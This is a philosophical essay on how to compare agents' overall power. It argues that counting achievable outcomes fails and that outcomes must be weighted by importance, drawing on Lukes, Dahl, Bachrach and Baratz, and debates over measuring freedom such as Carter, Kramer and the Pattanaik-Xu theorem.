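# Weighting outcomes by importance in comparisons of power

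## What a judgement of overall power compares

Overall power is an agent's total power, as distinct from its power to bring about any one thing. People often rank presidents, companies, unions and states by overall power, and political theorists have argued for decades about what such rankings are based on. In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) illustrates much of the difficulty with an example of two judges. One can sentence a defendant to death, while the other cannot but has a wider range of lesser sentences to choose from. Lukes thinks most people would call the first judge more powerful.

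A judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one who can't, even though the second may well have more sentences to choose from, such as fines, probation and finely graded prison terms. An execution ends a life, whereas the choice between a ten-month and an eleven-month term makes rather little difference to one. Lukes explains this by people's interests, meaning roughly what matters for how their lives go. On his account, someone who can affect what is basic to my life has more power in relation to me than someone who can affect only superficial parts of it. He similarly says that the Mafia, where it holds sway, has more power than other influential groups partly because it can do people greater harm and greater good.

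Few readers will quarrel with the verdict on the judges. It is harder to say what exactly the verdict compares.

### A capacity, used or unused

Neither judge needs to have sentenced anyone yet, because power is a capacity. A judge who could impose death but never does still has the power to impose it. Lukes begins from John Locke's definition of power as being able to make or receive a change, and adds being able to resist one. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a later dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, he repeats that agents can have power they never exercise, and power whose effects they do not intend. In this vocabulary, an outcome is any state of affairs that an agent can bring about or prevent.

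The exercise of power is easier to observe than the capacity itself, but a record of victories leaves out agents who never have to fight. When the political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven in the 1950s, he looked at who prevailed in decisions about urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, and he concluded that the city had no single ruling elite. This method would miss the power an authoritarian regime has when writers and journalists censor themselves. Lukes counts such a regime as all the more powerful because it doesn't have to act.

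Counting victories can also overstate the power of people who were lucky. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's definition of power as an individual's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction he wants. Someone on the winning side of a lopsided vote may get everything they wanted without having affected the result.

The other substitute for power is the means to it, such as money, status, soldiers and weapons. Lukes's counterexample is the United States, which had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq but found that this was not the same as power. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. What a sum of money can do, for instance, depends on how much money everyone else has. That seems right about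 money, but it gives up the simple version of the idea, since a bank balance alone no longer measures power. Lukes accepts that victories and resources are evidence of power, but objects to treating them as power itself.

### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring about or prevent outcomes of any kind. "Power over" is the narrower ability to secure other agents' compliance by constraining their choices. Lukes insists that power over requires both the constraint and the compliance. For example, a blackmailer has no power over a target who responds to the threat by publishing the letters himself.

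Theorists have long disagreed about whether power over others or power to do something is the more basic notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Max Weber and Dahl among those who define power as power over others, and Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt among those who define it as power to do something. In the first edition of his book, in 1974, Lukes argued against the second, wider definition because it obscures conflict, which he thought was the feature of power people care about most. By 2005 he had come to treat power over as one variety of power to. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, still describes two rival conceptions, one of which reduces all social power to power over others. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, rejects the opposition, arguing that power to also refers to social relations and that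 the two are aspects of a single concept.

A comparison of overall power can leave many questions about the nature of power open, but it needs a notion wide enough to include abilities that don't depend on anyone's compliance. Pablo Gilabert argues for such a notion in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*. He is responding to Rainer Forst, who holds that power works only by influencing how other people reason, so that killing or imprisoning someone is more likely a sign that power has broken down. Gilabert replies that dictators sometimes acquire weapons specifically to kill dissidents, whether or not the killing deters anyone else. He adds that a threat to kill can move people only if they believe that the person making it is able to kill them, and that this ability is already a power.

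The first judge's position has both parts. The judge has power in the narrow sense over a defendant who pleads guilty out of fear of execution. The execution itself requires no choice from the condemned. Any sensible estimate of the judge's total power would include both.

### One outcome and the total

Lukes says that whether an agent can bring about a given outcome is a clear-cut question. The answer may still be wrong, because it depends on what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise.

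*How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens 2009) gives an example in which whether a voter could have changed the result depends on what one holds fixed. Three people, A, B and C, decide a motion by simple majority, and all three vote no. If A had voted yes and the other two votes had stayed the same, the motion would still have failed by two to one. But suppose that A is an opinion leader and B always copies A's vote. If A had voted yes, B would have too, and the motion would have passed by two to one. Even so, finding out whether B really does follow A would settle the question.

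Power over a single outcome can also come in degrees. Gilabert defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Two players may both be able to win a game, although one is more likely to win when both try.

Other questions concern overall power. Lukes gives everyday examples: has the president's power increased, are trade unions in decline, and who is the most powerful member of the team? The first two compare an agent with its own past, and the third compares agents with one another. Answering any of them requires a total, which a complete list of what each agent can do does not supply. As Gilabert notes, A may have more power than B with respect to one outcome while B has more than A with respect to another. Those two facts alone do not determine which of them has more power overall.

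In the example of the two judges, everyone knows which sentences each judge can pass, but this doesn't settle which judge has more power. The ranking would be simple if one judge could pass every sentence the other could, and more. But each can pass sentences that the other can't, and Lukes thinks that most comparisons people care about are at least as complicated.

People still want judgements of overall power, and the philosopher Peter Morriss, on whose work Lukes builds, distinguishes three uses for them. In practical contexts, we need to know who can help or hurt us. Barry's version of this was that the powerful in any society must include the people the CIA would want to bribe. In moral contexts, we want to know whom to hold responsible, and people who show that they could not have prevented a disaster have an excuse. In evaluative contexts, we assess whole societies by asking how far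 their citizens can meet their own needs and are free from the power of others.

### Ability and ableness

Morriss also distinguishes two senses of "can", which he calls ability and ableness. Ability is what an agent can do across a range of circumstances, while ableness is what the agent can do in its actual circumstances.

A three-member committee shows the difference. If two members split, the third has the ableness to pass or defeat the motion. If the other two agree, the third can do neither. The third member has the same vote under the same rules in both cases, and only the other two members' choices differ.

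For any member, the other two can vote in four ways (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes, no–no), and they split in two of the four. If all the ways of voting are equally likely, each member has a probability of one half of casting a decisive vote. Beisbart and Bovens set out this calculation, which yields the Banzhaf measure, as the standard approach to voting power. On any particular day, a member's vote either decides the result or does not. The figure of one half, which is the same for all three members, is an average over days on which the others might vote differently.

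Theorists disagree about how to describe the member who turns out to be decisive. According to *Ableness and ability* (Dowding 1990), Barry credits this pivotal voter with ableness but not ability. Dowding himself says the pivot has neither, because the pivot's position comes from the chance ordering of everyone's preferences. He argues that each member has a resource, which they can use to powerful effect under the right conditions, and that the pivot's power depends on someone realising that those conditions hold. He has a point, since a member who doesn't know that the others are split can't demand anything in return for the deciding vote. But that vote still decides the motion, so his objection seems to bear more on whether the pivot can exploit the position than on whether the pivot's vote makes a difference.

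Lukes keeps the distinction but replaces Morriss's terms, which he finds artificial, with "context-transcending" and "context-bound" ability. He also notes that obstacles affect the two differently. Context-bound ability, or what I can do here and now, is greatest when I meet the least resistance, while context-transcending ability, or what I can do across many contexts, is greater the more resistance I could overcome. A government with a weak opposition and a government strong enough to override a fierce one may be able to pass the same laws this year, but they are hardly equal in power.

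The ranking of the two judges also depends on whether we compare ability or ableness. If no capital case comes before the first judge all year, that judge has the ability to impose a death sentence but lacks the ableness. For that year, the second judge, who has a wider range of lesser sentences, might have the better claim to be more powerful. People who call the first judge more powerful without asking whether that judge will hear any capital cases presumably mean ability.

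### Scope and significance

On Lukes's account, assessing overall power requires two kinds of judgement. One is about scope, or what counts as power, and the other is about significance, or how much the various outcomes matter.

The choice between ability and ableness is one decision about scope. Others are whether to count unintended effects and failures to act. Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects", so by his definition a polling firm that unintentionally sways an election has shown no power in doing so. Lukes counts unintended effects if they are foreseeable. His examples are business decisions to invest or raise prices, which open or close opportunities for people the decision-maker will never meet. He also counts some failures to act, such as the refusal of the United States under George W. Bush to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. An observer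 who uses a wider scope will find more power in the world and may also rank agents differently. A large investor whose decisions reshape towns as a side effect will rank much higher for Lukes than for Russell.

Measuring power by scope alone treats all outcomes that pass the test as equal, though some plainly matter more than others. Lukes remarks that he moves currents of air whenever he speaks. That is a power, but nobody would think him more powerful because of it. Judging overall power therefore requires giving each outcome an importance weight, a measure of how much it counts towards the total. Lukes holds that assigning these weights always takes a value judgement.

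Judgements of scope and weight are not fully separate in practice. Lukes's preferred definition of power in social life refers to abilities to bring about *significant* effects, which excludes moving air before any weighing starts. In effect, this judgement of scope gives moving air a weight of zero. Dahl's study of New Haven is a less obvious example. He confined it to key issues, and an issue was key if it affected large numbers of citizens. However carefully he then recorded who won, he had already used a view about which outcomes matter to select the issues.

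In the example of the judges, at least, the question of which outcomes count is clearly separate from the question of how much each one counts. A comparison can include or exclude unintended effects and refusals to act. As long as it concerns ability, it still covers the death sentence and the lesser sentences, and the second judge may still be able to impose more of them. Changing which outcomes count will not put the first judge ahead if the sentences are all treated alike. If the first judge has more power, it is because one outcome outweighs many others.

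## Why counting achievable outcomes does not measure power

Comparisons of power would not need importance weights if simply counting outcomes gave sensible rankings. In the simplest version, an agent's overall power is the number of different outcomes it can bring about or prevent. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide what people want or what is good for them, so two observers with opposite politics should arrive at the same figure.

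*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) describes a similar idea in political science, a definition by James March that compares two people's influence by how far each can narrow down what will happen. Suppose a committee's chair and an ordinary member both vote on a motion, but the chair's vote alone decides it. If the chair votes no, only one result is possible, whereas if the member votes no, two are, since the chair could still vote either way. By this definition, the chair has more influence.

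Riker presents March's definition as using "some measure" on the set of possible outcomes. Counting them is the most obvious choice, but a measure that gave some outcomes more weight than others would fit the definition equally well.

### Trivial outcomes

A plain count has to include the air currents Lukes creates whenever he speaks. Each sentence he could say would move the air a little differently, so his voice alone gives him thousands of achievable outcomes.

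Suppose that each of the two judges in the example can make ten thousand different remarks from the bench. The first can also pass four sentences, including death, and the second can pass forty, none of which is death. The totals are 10,004 and 10,040, so by this count the judges are almost equal in power, with the second slightly ahead. The death penalty makes up about one ten-thousandth of the first judge's power. Also by this count, a judge who lost their voice for a week and had to sentence people in writing would lose far more power than a judge who lost the authority to sentence anyone.

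Nearly everyone has trivial powers, such as the ability to talk, but these distort a comparison based on counting outcomes unless they cancel almost exactly. If the first judge could make thirty-seven more remarks than the second, the count would correctly rank the first judge as more powerful, but for an irrelevant reason. People's trivial powers often differ enormously. Someone with a piano can play about 28 billion billion different sequences of ten notes, more than the number of laws any parliament could pass.

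Leaving out trivial outcomes already weights outcomes by importance, because it gives the trivial ones a weight of zero. Even then, the second judge would have forty outcomes to the first judge's four, because a fine is not trivial to the person who has to pay it. Ranking the first judge as more powerful requires finer distinctions of importance among the remaining outcomes.

### How finely to divide outcomes

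Counting also requires a rule for when two outcomes are different. Suppose one official controls a government building's thermostat, which has ten settings, and another decides whether to sign a death warrant. The first official has ten outcomes and the second has two, so the first counts as five times as powerful. If we distinguish hundredths of a setting, the first official has a thousand outcomes and the ratio rises to five hundred to one, although neither official has gained or lost any power.

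We can divide the warrant decision in the same way. The second official could sign the warrant in any of the 480 minutes of a working day, in blue or black ink, which makes 960 ways of signing and one of not signing. The two officials now have nearly the same number of achievable outcomes, and we could give either of them the higher count by drawing finer distinctions.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner have defended value-free counting in the measurement of freedom against objections of this kind. Using the same units for everyone is the natural response, but it doesn't always settle the ranking, because there may be several units to choose from. Suppose that one technician can set a loudspeaker anywhere from 1 to 10 watts, and another can set it anywhere from 20 to 100 watts. In steps of one watt, the first technician has a range of 9 steps and the second has 80. Sound engineers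 often use decibels instead, a scale that goes up by ten whenever the wattage rises tenfold. In steps of one decibel, the first technician has a range of 10 and the second has about 7, so the ranking reverses.

One sensible reason to use decibels is that they correspond better to how loud a sound seems, but that reason depends on what listeners notice. Counting outcomes was supposed to work without considering how they affect anyone.

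Larger units have the same problem. Lukes considers what he calls issue-scope, the number of different issues on which an agent can determine the outcome. He imagines two government ministers, one who can push through a single favoured policy and another who can win on several. He thinks the second has more power, other things being equal, and compares power over a single issue to money that can buy only a narrow range of things. But he concedes that people may disagree about what counts as one issue. A minister who wins on hospital building and on nurses' pay has won on two issues, or on only one if health policy counts as a single issue. Lukes also concedes that the significance of the issues matters.

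### Comparisons that need no weights

We can make some comparisons of power without counting or weighting outcomes. If A can bring about everything B can and something else, A has more power than B. This rule is the inclusion ordering, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney has stated formally. For example, a judge who can pass every sentence a magistrate can, as well as longer ones, has more power to punish, and we can tell this without knowing how bad any of the sentences are.

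If each outcome is given a non-negative weight, an agent's total is the sum of the weights of the outcomes it can achieve. When A can achieve everything B can, A's total is at least as high as B's, and it is higher if any of the extra outcomes has a positive weight. When each can achieve something the other can't, the ranking depends on the weights, since a large enough weight on an outcome only A can achieve puts A first, and the same is true for B. So the inclusion ordering, which ranks A at least as high as B when A can achieve everything B can, gives exactly the rankings that people can agree on even if they completely disagree about which outcomes matter.

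Checking whether A can do everything B can is also less sensitive than counting to how we divide outcomes. If A can, then A's list of achievable outcomes will usually still contain B's when we describe the outcomes more finely, even though both lists usually get longer. The exception is when the finer description reveals something only B can do. For instance, A and B may both be able to heat a room, but only B may be able to hold it at exactly 19 degrees.

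Lukes also allows comparisons between agents who have power over the same issue. One has more power than another if they can prevail in a wider range of circumstances, give up less to prevail, or bring about further significant consequences. A prime minister who could pass a budget through a hostile parliament has more power over the budget than one who could pass it only through a friendly parliament. This comparison applies inclusion to circumstances instead of outcomes. The test of further consequences, unlike inclusion, requires a judgement of which consequences are significant.

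The problem with inclusion is that it ranks few pairs of agents. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of two agents, A and B, can achieve each of ten outcomes. Each outcome then has four equally likely results: both agents can achieve it, neither can, only A can, or only B can. A's list of achievable outcomes contains all of B's if "only B" never occurs, which has a probability of (3/4)^10, or about 6 per cent. B's list contains all of A's with the same probability. Excluding cases where the lists are identical, inclusion ranks the two agents about 11 per cent of the time. With twenty outcomes, it ranks them less than 1 per cent of the time.

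Real powers don't come from coin tosses. Money and office help with many things at once, so someone who can do one impressive thing can often do others. But trivial outcomes complicate the comparison here too. A president can do a great many things that a prisoner can't, yet the prisoner can decide to hum at noon, and the president may have no way to make the prisoner hum. So neither can do everything the other can. The president plainly has more power, but to say so we have to disregard trivial outcomes like the humming.

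Lukes observes that we mostly compare agents whose powers concern different issues. For example, a central bank can raise interest rates and a supreme court can strike down laws, but neither has the other's power.

### Dahl on comparing different scopes

Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, approached the problem through power over people. His intuitive idea was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

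M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100. Dahl's power over Jones's reading by means of this threat is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

This works well when two people are trying to get the same response from the same group. Suppose the probability that at least two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support federal aid to education is 0.6, and Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, can raise it to 0.8, while Dahl can't change it. Johnson clearly has more power over the senators on this question.

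Comparisons become much harder when the responses and the people differ as well. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam with near certainty. The New Haven police could prevent about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. To decide which of them had more power, we could multiply the number of students by the change in probability, but this would assume that sitting an exam and moving a car count equally. Dahl thought the question had no answer unless we were prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable, because there was "no valid way of combining the three variables" of scope, number of people and change in probability.

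Dahl used "scope" to mean the range of responses an agent can get from others, and he gave a domestic example to show that there is no natural way to measure its size. Suppose Dahl can get his son to bathe every evening and to brush his teeth, while his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. On the narrowest definition Dahl considered, one scope is greater than another only if it includes all of the other's responses, so neither father has the greater scope. At the other extreme, if we treat all three responses as comparable and count them, Dahl's scope is greater by two to one. He added that counting people raises the same difficulty, since influencing 49 undergraduates is hardly equivalent to influencing 49 senators.

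Dahl left comparability undefined and said that researchers must settle it according to the purpose of their study. This is reasonable advice for someone with a specific question. A researcher who wants to explain why tax bills pass, for example, can treat votes on tax bills as comparable and ignore everything else. But the advice doesn't help much with overall power, because someone who asks which of two people is more powerful in total has no narrower purpose for deciding what to leave out.

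Some of Dahl's own data illustrate this. He and two colleagues, one of them March, ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Of the eleven senators in the top group on foreign policy, only three were also in the top group on tax, and four were in the bottom group. The rankings are shaky, because they use a senator's recorded vote as evidence of what he did beforehand. A senator who guessed which side would win and voted with it would look very influential. Warren Magnuson was in the top group on foreign policy and the bottom group on tax, and Harry Byrd was the other way round. Even if the rankings are right, we couldn't work out which of them had more power over the Senate as a whole by collecting more votes of the same kind. We would need to know how much foreign policy counts compared with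 tax.

### Key decisions in New Haven

Dahl's best-known study, *Who Governs?* (1961), raises the same difficulty for a whole city. For each decision, Dahl identified who had successfully proposed something, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals had failed. He recorded these as individual successes and defeats, and considered the people with the largest share of all the successes the most influential.

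A tally like this counts every success equally. Someone who won two disputes over minor school rules would score twice as high as someone who won approval for rebuilding the city centre. Dahl didn't take such figures too literally. He drew a diagram of how influence might be distributed among New Haven's citizens, then remarked that "one cannot measure influence so precisely".

Dahl's main conclusion, that the city had no single ruling elite, did not depend on a grand total. He found that no group could win in every area where the others could, which is closer to a finding about inclusion than to a count. But this leaves open whether one area, such as urban renewal, mattered so much more than the others that its leaders were the most powerful people in the city, and whether Dahl had looked at the right areas.

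He had some criteria for choosing them. In 1958 he had argued that the way to test for a ruling elite was to take a fair sample of "key political decisions" on which the supposed elite disagreed with other groups, and see whether it regularly got its way. An issue could be key only if groups actually disagreed about it, and he accepted that disagreement alone might not be enough. In New Haven he also looked for issues that affected many people.

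Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this approach had no objective way to tell important issues from unimportant ones. Their objection has some force for New Haven's leading businessmen, whom Dahl called the Economic Notables. Dahl reported that the Notables' main aim was to keep taxes down, and that mayors appointed businessmen to the city's Board of Finance to reassure them. But Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that he didn't examine the board's actual decisions or their effects on the public schools. If he had included the board's decisions among his key issues, the Notables might have scored considerably higher.

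The 2015 article *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* defends Dahl against critics who confuse his general concept of power with the working definitions he adopted for particular studies. The defense is fair, and nothing in his 1957 definition implies that all successes are equal. But it doesn't answer the objection about New Haven, which concerns how he chose the decisions to study. Even Wolfinger (1971), who defended Dahl's approach, noted in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that two writers on his side, Nelson Polsby and Andrew McFarland, had offered criteria for selecting issues without saying where to draw the line between important and unimportant ones.

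### Issues that threaten the powerful

In a 1970 book that Lukes quotes, Bachrach and Baratz called an issue "key" if it seriously threatened the power or authority of whoever dominated policy-making at the time. They meant demands for lasting change in both who gets what and how the community decides it. They also thought the most important issues might never reach a vote, because the people in charge could keep them off the agenda.

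This test seems to capture some power that Dahl's tally misses. A group that wins ten minor disputes and never lets anyone question its control of the budget may be more powerful than a count of its victories would show. Whether a proposal threatens the people in charge is also at least partly a factual question, so a researcher could investigate it without deciding whether the proposal is good.

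However, a researcher who applies the test has to know who currently dominates policy-making, which is a large part of what the study was supposed to find out. The test also makes counting harder. A researcher can list the proposals a council voted on, but not all the proposals people might have made if they had expected a hearing. One suppressed demand for better housing could equally be counted as fifty suppressed demands about rents, repairs and evictions. Wolfinger complained that the authors' notion of a "nondecision", their term for a decision that stifles a challenge, had become so broad that someone seemed to make one whenever they won. He noted that the examples in their Baltimore study included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces.

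Even a researcher who overcame these problems would only have sorted issues into key and not key, and would still need to say how much each key issue counts. I also doubt that the test sorts them correctly. Suppose a city's water supply is contaminated, and the mayor, the businessmen and everyone else want to clean it up but disagree about how. The choice could affect every resident's health without threatening anyone's control of the city. It isn't a key issue by Bachrach and Baratz's definition, but it would rank near the top by Dahl's standard, which is how many people an issue affects. To choose between these standards, we have to decide whether the residents' health matters more than who runs the city.

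## The defence of value-free counting in the measurement of freedom

Philosophers who compare people's freedom also have to choose between counting and weighting by importance, and some defend counting. They have made the most developed case for a measure that ignores importance, so it is worth checking whether their arguments also hold for power.

### Traffic lights and religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known argument against counting. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), he criticised theories that define freedom only as the absence of interference by others. He compared Britain with Albania. Albania's communist government had banned religious practice, but its capital had far fewer traffic lights than London. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, usually once a week, while traffic lights held up nearly everyone every day. If we count restricted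 acts, Albania may well come out as the freer country.

Taylor thought this was absurd and concluded that we have to weight freedoms by their significance. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) explains his reasoning. For Taylor, freedom matters because people have purposes, so one person is freer than another if they can pursue more purposes or more important ones. A red light hardly affects anyone's purposes, but a ban on worship can stop a believer from doing what matters most to them.

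A defender of counting can dispute how the options are counted. Carter and others treat an option as a whole sequence of actions. People under a totalitarian regime can usually criticise the government, but they can't then carry on with their lives as normal. Suppose someone makes ten yes-or-no choices in a day, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible days. The first choice is whether to pray in public. If the police respond to prayer by locking the person up until midnight, the 512 possible days that begin with prayer shrink to one. A driver who runs a red light may have to pay a fine, but can still do almost anything with the rest of the day. Counted this way, Albania's ban could easily remove more options than Britain's traffic lights.

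This reply gives the right answer, but only because the punishment is severe. If the police instead locked up anyone who wore a green hat, people would lose the same number of possible days. A defender of counting could accept this and add that the two bans take away equal amounts of freedom, though one is much worse. This is roughly Carter's view, since he separates how much freedom a person has from how valuable the particular freedoms are.

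### Steiner's ratio and Carter's physical measure

In 1983 Steiner proposed a formula for a person's degree of freedom:

F / (F + U)

Here F is the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from doing, and U is the number that other people prevent. Steiner included U because he thought that counting only available actions would confuse freedom with ability. For example, one person may be unable to walk more than 100 metres because of a disability, and another because attackers always stop her. The two can walk equally far, but only the second is unfree to walk further.

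The formula has some odd results. Someone who is not prevented from doing anything scores 1, whether they have ten actions open to them or a thousand. If other people then prevent the person with a thousand options from doing ten further things, that person's score drops to about 0.99, below that of the person with ten. Cote points out that Steiner's reasons support only the idea that freedom rises with F and falls with U. Other formulas, such as F − U, fit that idea at least as well and can rank people differently.

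In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter keeps Steiner's ratio and tries to settle which actions to count as distinct. He follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that actions are bodily movements, however many ways they can be described. A driver who signals a turn by stretching an arm out of the window has performed one action. But if we counted only movements, two people who could make the same movements would count as equally free, even if one of them could achieve far more by making them. Carter therefore weights each movement in proportion to the space and time its foreseeable effects take up. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first person's clap counts for more, by an amount that depends on the size of the avalanche.

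When different movements would cause the same events, as when someone could fire a gun with either hand, Carter counts those events only once. He also divides space and time into small cells, so that each person has a finite number of possible actions.

Carter weights outcomes by physical size instead of importance. This avoids judgements about what matters, but it can give more weight to outcomes that matter less. An avalanche in an empty valley fills far more space than the poisoning of one person's drink, so Carter's weights would assign more freedom to the person who can cause the avalanche.

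Carter argues that his measure still agrees with many ordinary judgements. For example, a choice of 21 detergents seems to offer little more freedom than a choice of seven. He can explain this because washing clothes with one brand causes nearly the same events as washing them with another. Cote doubts that the explanation works in general. The pizzerias of an Italian city are in different buildings, so visits to two of them overlap very little, although they all serve pizza. Someone at a computer can watch a film, play chess or mark essays without leaving the chair. These activities overlap almost completely in space and time, but they are very different things to be able to do.

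Nobody could take all these measurements, so Carter suggests practical substitutes. One is the market value of a person's possessions and skills, since more money generally makes more actions available. He would combine this with scores for different types of freedom. Figures in the economist Amartya Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) suggest why money alone would be a poor guide. In 1984, income per head was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Carter could reply that sixteen more years of life make many more actions available. But Sen cares about the difference because he considers avoiding an early death a "momentous capability", which is a judgement of importance.

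### Why value freedom as such?

Even if the count were easy, we would need a reason to care about the result. Carter's reason is that freedom has what he calls non-specific value, meaning value beyond that of being free to do particular things. Money is valuable in a similar way, because people want more of it before they know what they will spend it on.

Carter supports this in several ways. He cites Isaiah Berlin's observation that a man struggling against his chains need not know how he will use his freedom. He argues that having many options open is useful because people's aims change and they cannot be sure what they will want. He also argues that because liberals want the state to stay neutral between ideas of a good life, they should be reluctant to let it decide which options are worth having. Finally, he connects freedom with autonomy. Taking risks, sticking to a principle and admitting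 mistakes are part of running one's own life, and people can do these things in pursuit of almost any aim.

The argument from uncertainty supports counting only if the uncertainty is extreme. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a method proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow. We assign a probability to each set of preferences a person might turn out to have, and judge a menu of options by how good its best option would be on average. Suppose there are three options, worth 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference, and every order is equally likely. A menu with one option is then worth 2 on average, a menu with two is worth about 2.67, and a menu with all three is worth 3. The method ranks menus just as counting would, because only the number of options matters.

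But hardly anyone is that uncertain about what they will want. A person may not know whether they will prefer fish or pasta next month, but they know that they will prefer either to poison. Once some preferences are more likely than others, Arrow's method no longer treats all options alike, and it values a menu of fish and pasta more highly than one of fish and poison.

Another of Carter's arguments builds on one by the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Suppose an option adds to our overall freedom only to the extent that it is valuable. Then its value already gives us a reason to provide it, and talk of overall freedom adds nothing. Carter concludes that if freedom as such is valuable, we must be able to measure it without asking how valuable the options are.

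According to Cote, the argument may count against measures that reward good options but not against measures that reward dissimilar ones, since we can ask how dissimilar two options are without asking how good either is. One of Cote's suggestions is to treat options as more dissimilar the less likely people are to be indifferent between them. This doesn't require anyone to judge which option is better, though it brings in people's preferences.

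Sen accepts part of Carter's distinction. He separates the extent of a person's freedom from its importance for their well-being, and warns against confusing the two. But he holds that combining someone's capabilities into a single measure requires relative weights, and that choosing them is "inescapably evaluational".

### Kramer's middle position

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer defends a compromise in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). He first counts what people are free and unfree to do, as Steiner and Carter do, and then adjusts the count for the value of the freedoms.

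Kramer's basic formula is Steiner's with the numerator squared, F² / (F + U). According to Cote, Kramer squares it because what people can do should matter more than what others prevent them from doing. The change removes the odd result above. Someone with ten actions open and none prevented now scores 10, while someone with a thousand open and ten prevented scores about 990. The exponent is arbitrary, though, and a cube would serve the same purpose.

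The adjustment for value makes a larger difference. Suppose that traffic lights remove 300 units of freedom and a ban on worship removes 100. The ban is the smaller restriction by a plain count, but if freedom of worship is multiplied by five, the ban removes 500 units. Any multiplier above three makes the ban the greater restriction, so the ranking depends on a judgement about how much religion matters compared with driving.

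If options are counted first and then weighted by importance, minor freedoms still count as long as every multiplier stays above zero, so someone who gains thousands of them becomes freer. This seems a reasonable compromise between Carter and Taylor, but it gives up the main attraction of counting, which was that people with opposed values could agree on the total.

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

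Economists have instead asked which general principles a ranking of freedom should satisfy. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting is the only method that satisfies three plausible principles.

Let A and B be menus, each a finite set of options from which a person picks exactly one. We write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same amount. The ranking has to be reflexive (A ≽ A) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

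The principle of *indifference between no-choice situations* is that any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice:

{x} ~ {y}

*Strict monotonicity* is the principle that two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. If x and y are different, then:

{x, y} ≻ {y}

According to *independence*, adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then:

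A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}

Together, these imply that A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B.

The argument begins with menus of the same size. A menu containing only a train and a menu containing only a car offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. By independence, they remain equal if we add a bus to both, then a bicycle, and so on. Replacing one option in a menu with another therefore never changes the amount of freedom. A series of such replacements can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

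A train and a car together offer more freedom than a car alone. Independence preserves this difference when we add a bus, or any further options, to both menus, so an extra option always increases freedom. To compare a large menu with a small one, we remove options from the large one until the two are the same size. The reduced menu offers as much freedom as the small one, so the large menu must offer more.

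### Which principle to give up

Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule "naive" and didn't regard their result as a defence of it. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they saw the result as a kind of impossibility theorem and blamed independence. In their example, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom. Independence implies that they are still equal if we add a red car to each, but a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour.

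The natural repair is to let an added option count for more when it is further from the options already on the menu. Van Hees shows that this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and an option's distance from a menu is its distance from the nearest option on it. A menu with only the one-week holiday offers as much freedom as a menu with only the four-week holiday. If we add the three-week holiday to each, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one than from four. Two weeks is equally far from both of these menus, so adding it preserves the order, and {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. Counting different options for more is therefore not yet a consistent rule, though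 other ways of measuring diversity may avoid the contradiction.

Sen objected to the whole framework, not just to independence, because it ignores people's preferences. In one of his examples, which Cote discusses, someone who already has an interesting life open to them doesn't become freer by gaining the option of being beheaded at dawn. This conflicts directly with strict monotonicity.

Indifference between no-choice situations also ignores preferences, and Foster traces the theorem mainly to this principle. He shows that if we weaken strict monotonicity, so that it requires only that a second option not reduce freedom, the only new possibility is a ranking on which all menus are equal. If we also weaken independence, so that it applies only when we add options and not when we remove them, we get rankings that count options only up to some limit. None of these rankings depends on what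 the options are. Foster thinks that if we know what a person prefers, those who want to ignore it when comparing single options should explain why.

Cote disagrees, and considers it certain that two people with no choice are equally unfree. This is hard to deny as a claim about freedom of choice. A prisoner in a comfortable cell is better off than one in a cold cell, but if neither can change their conditions, it would be strange to call the first freer.

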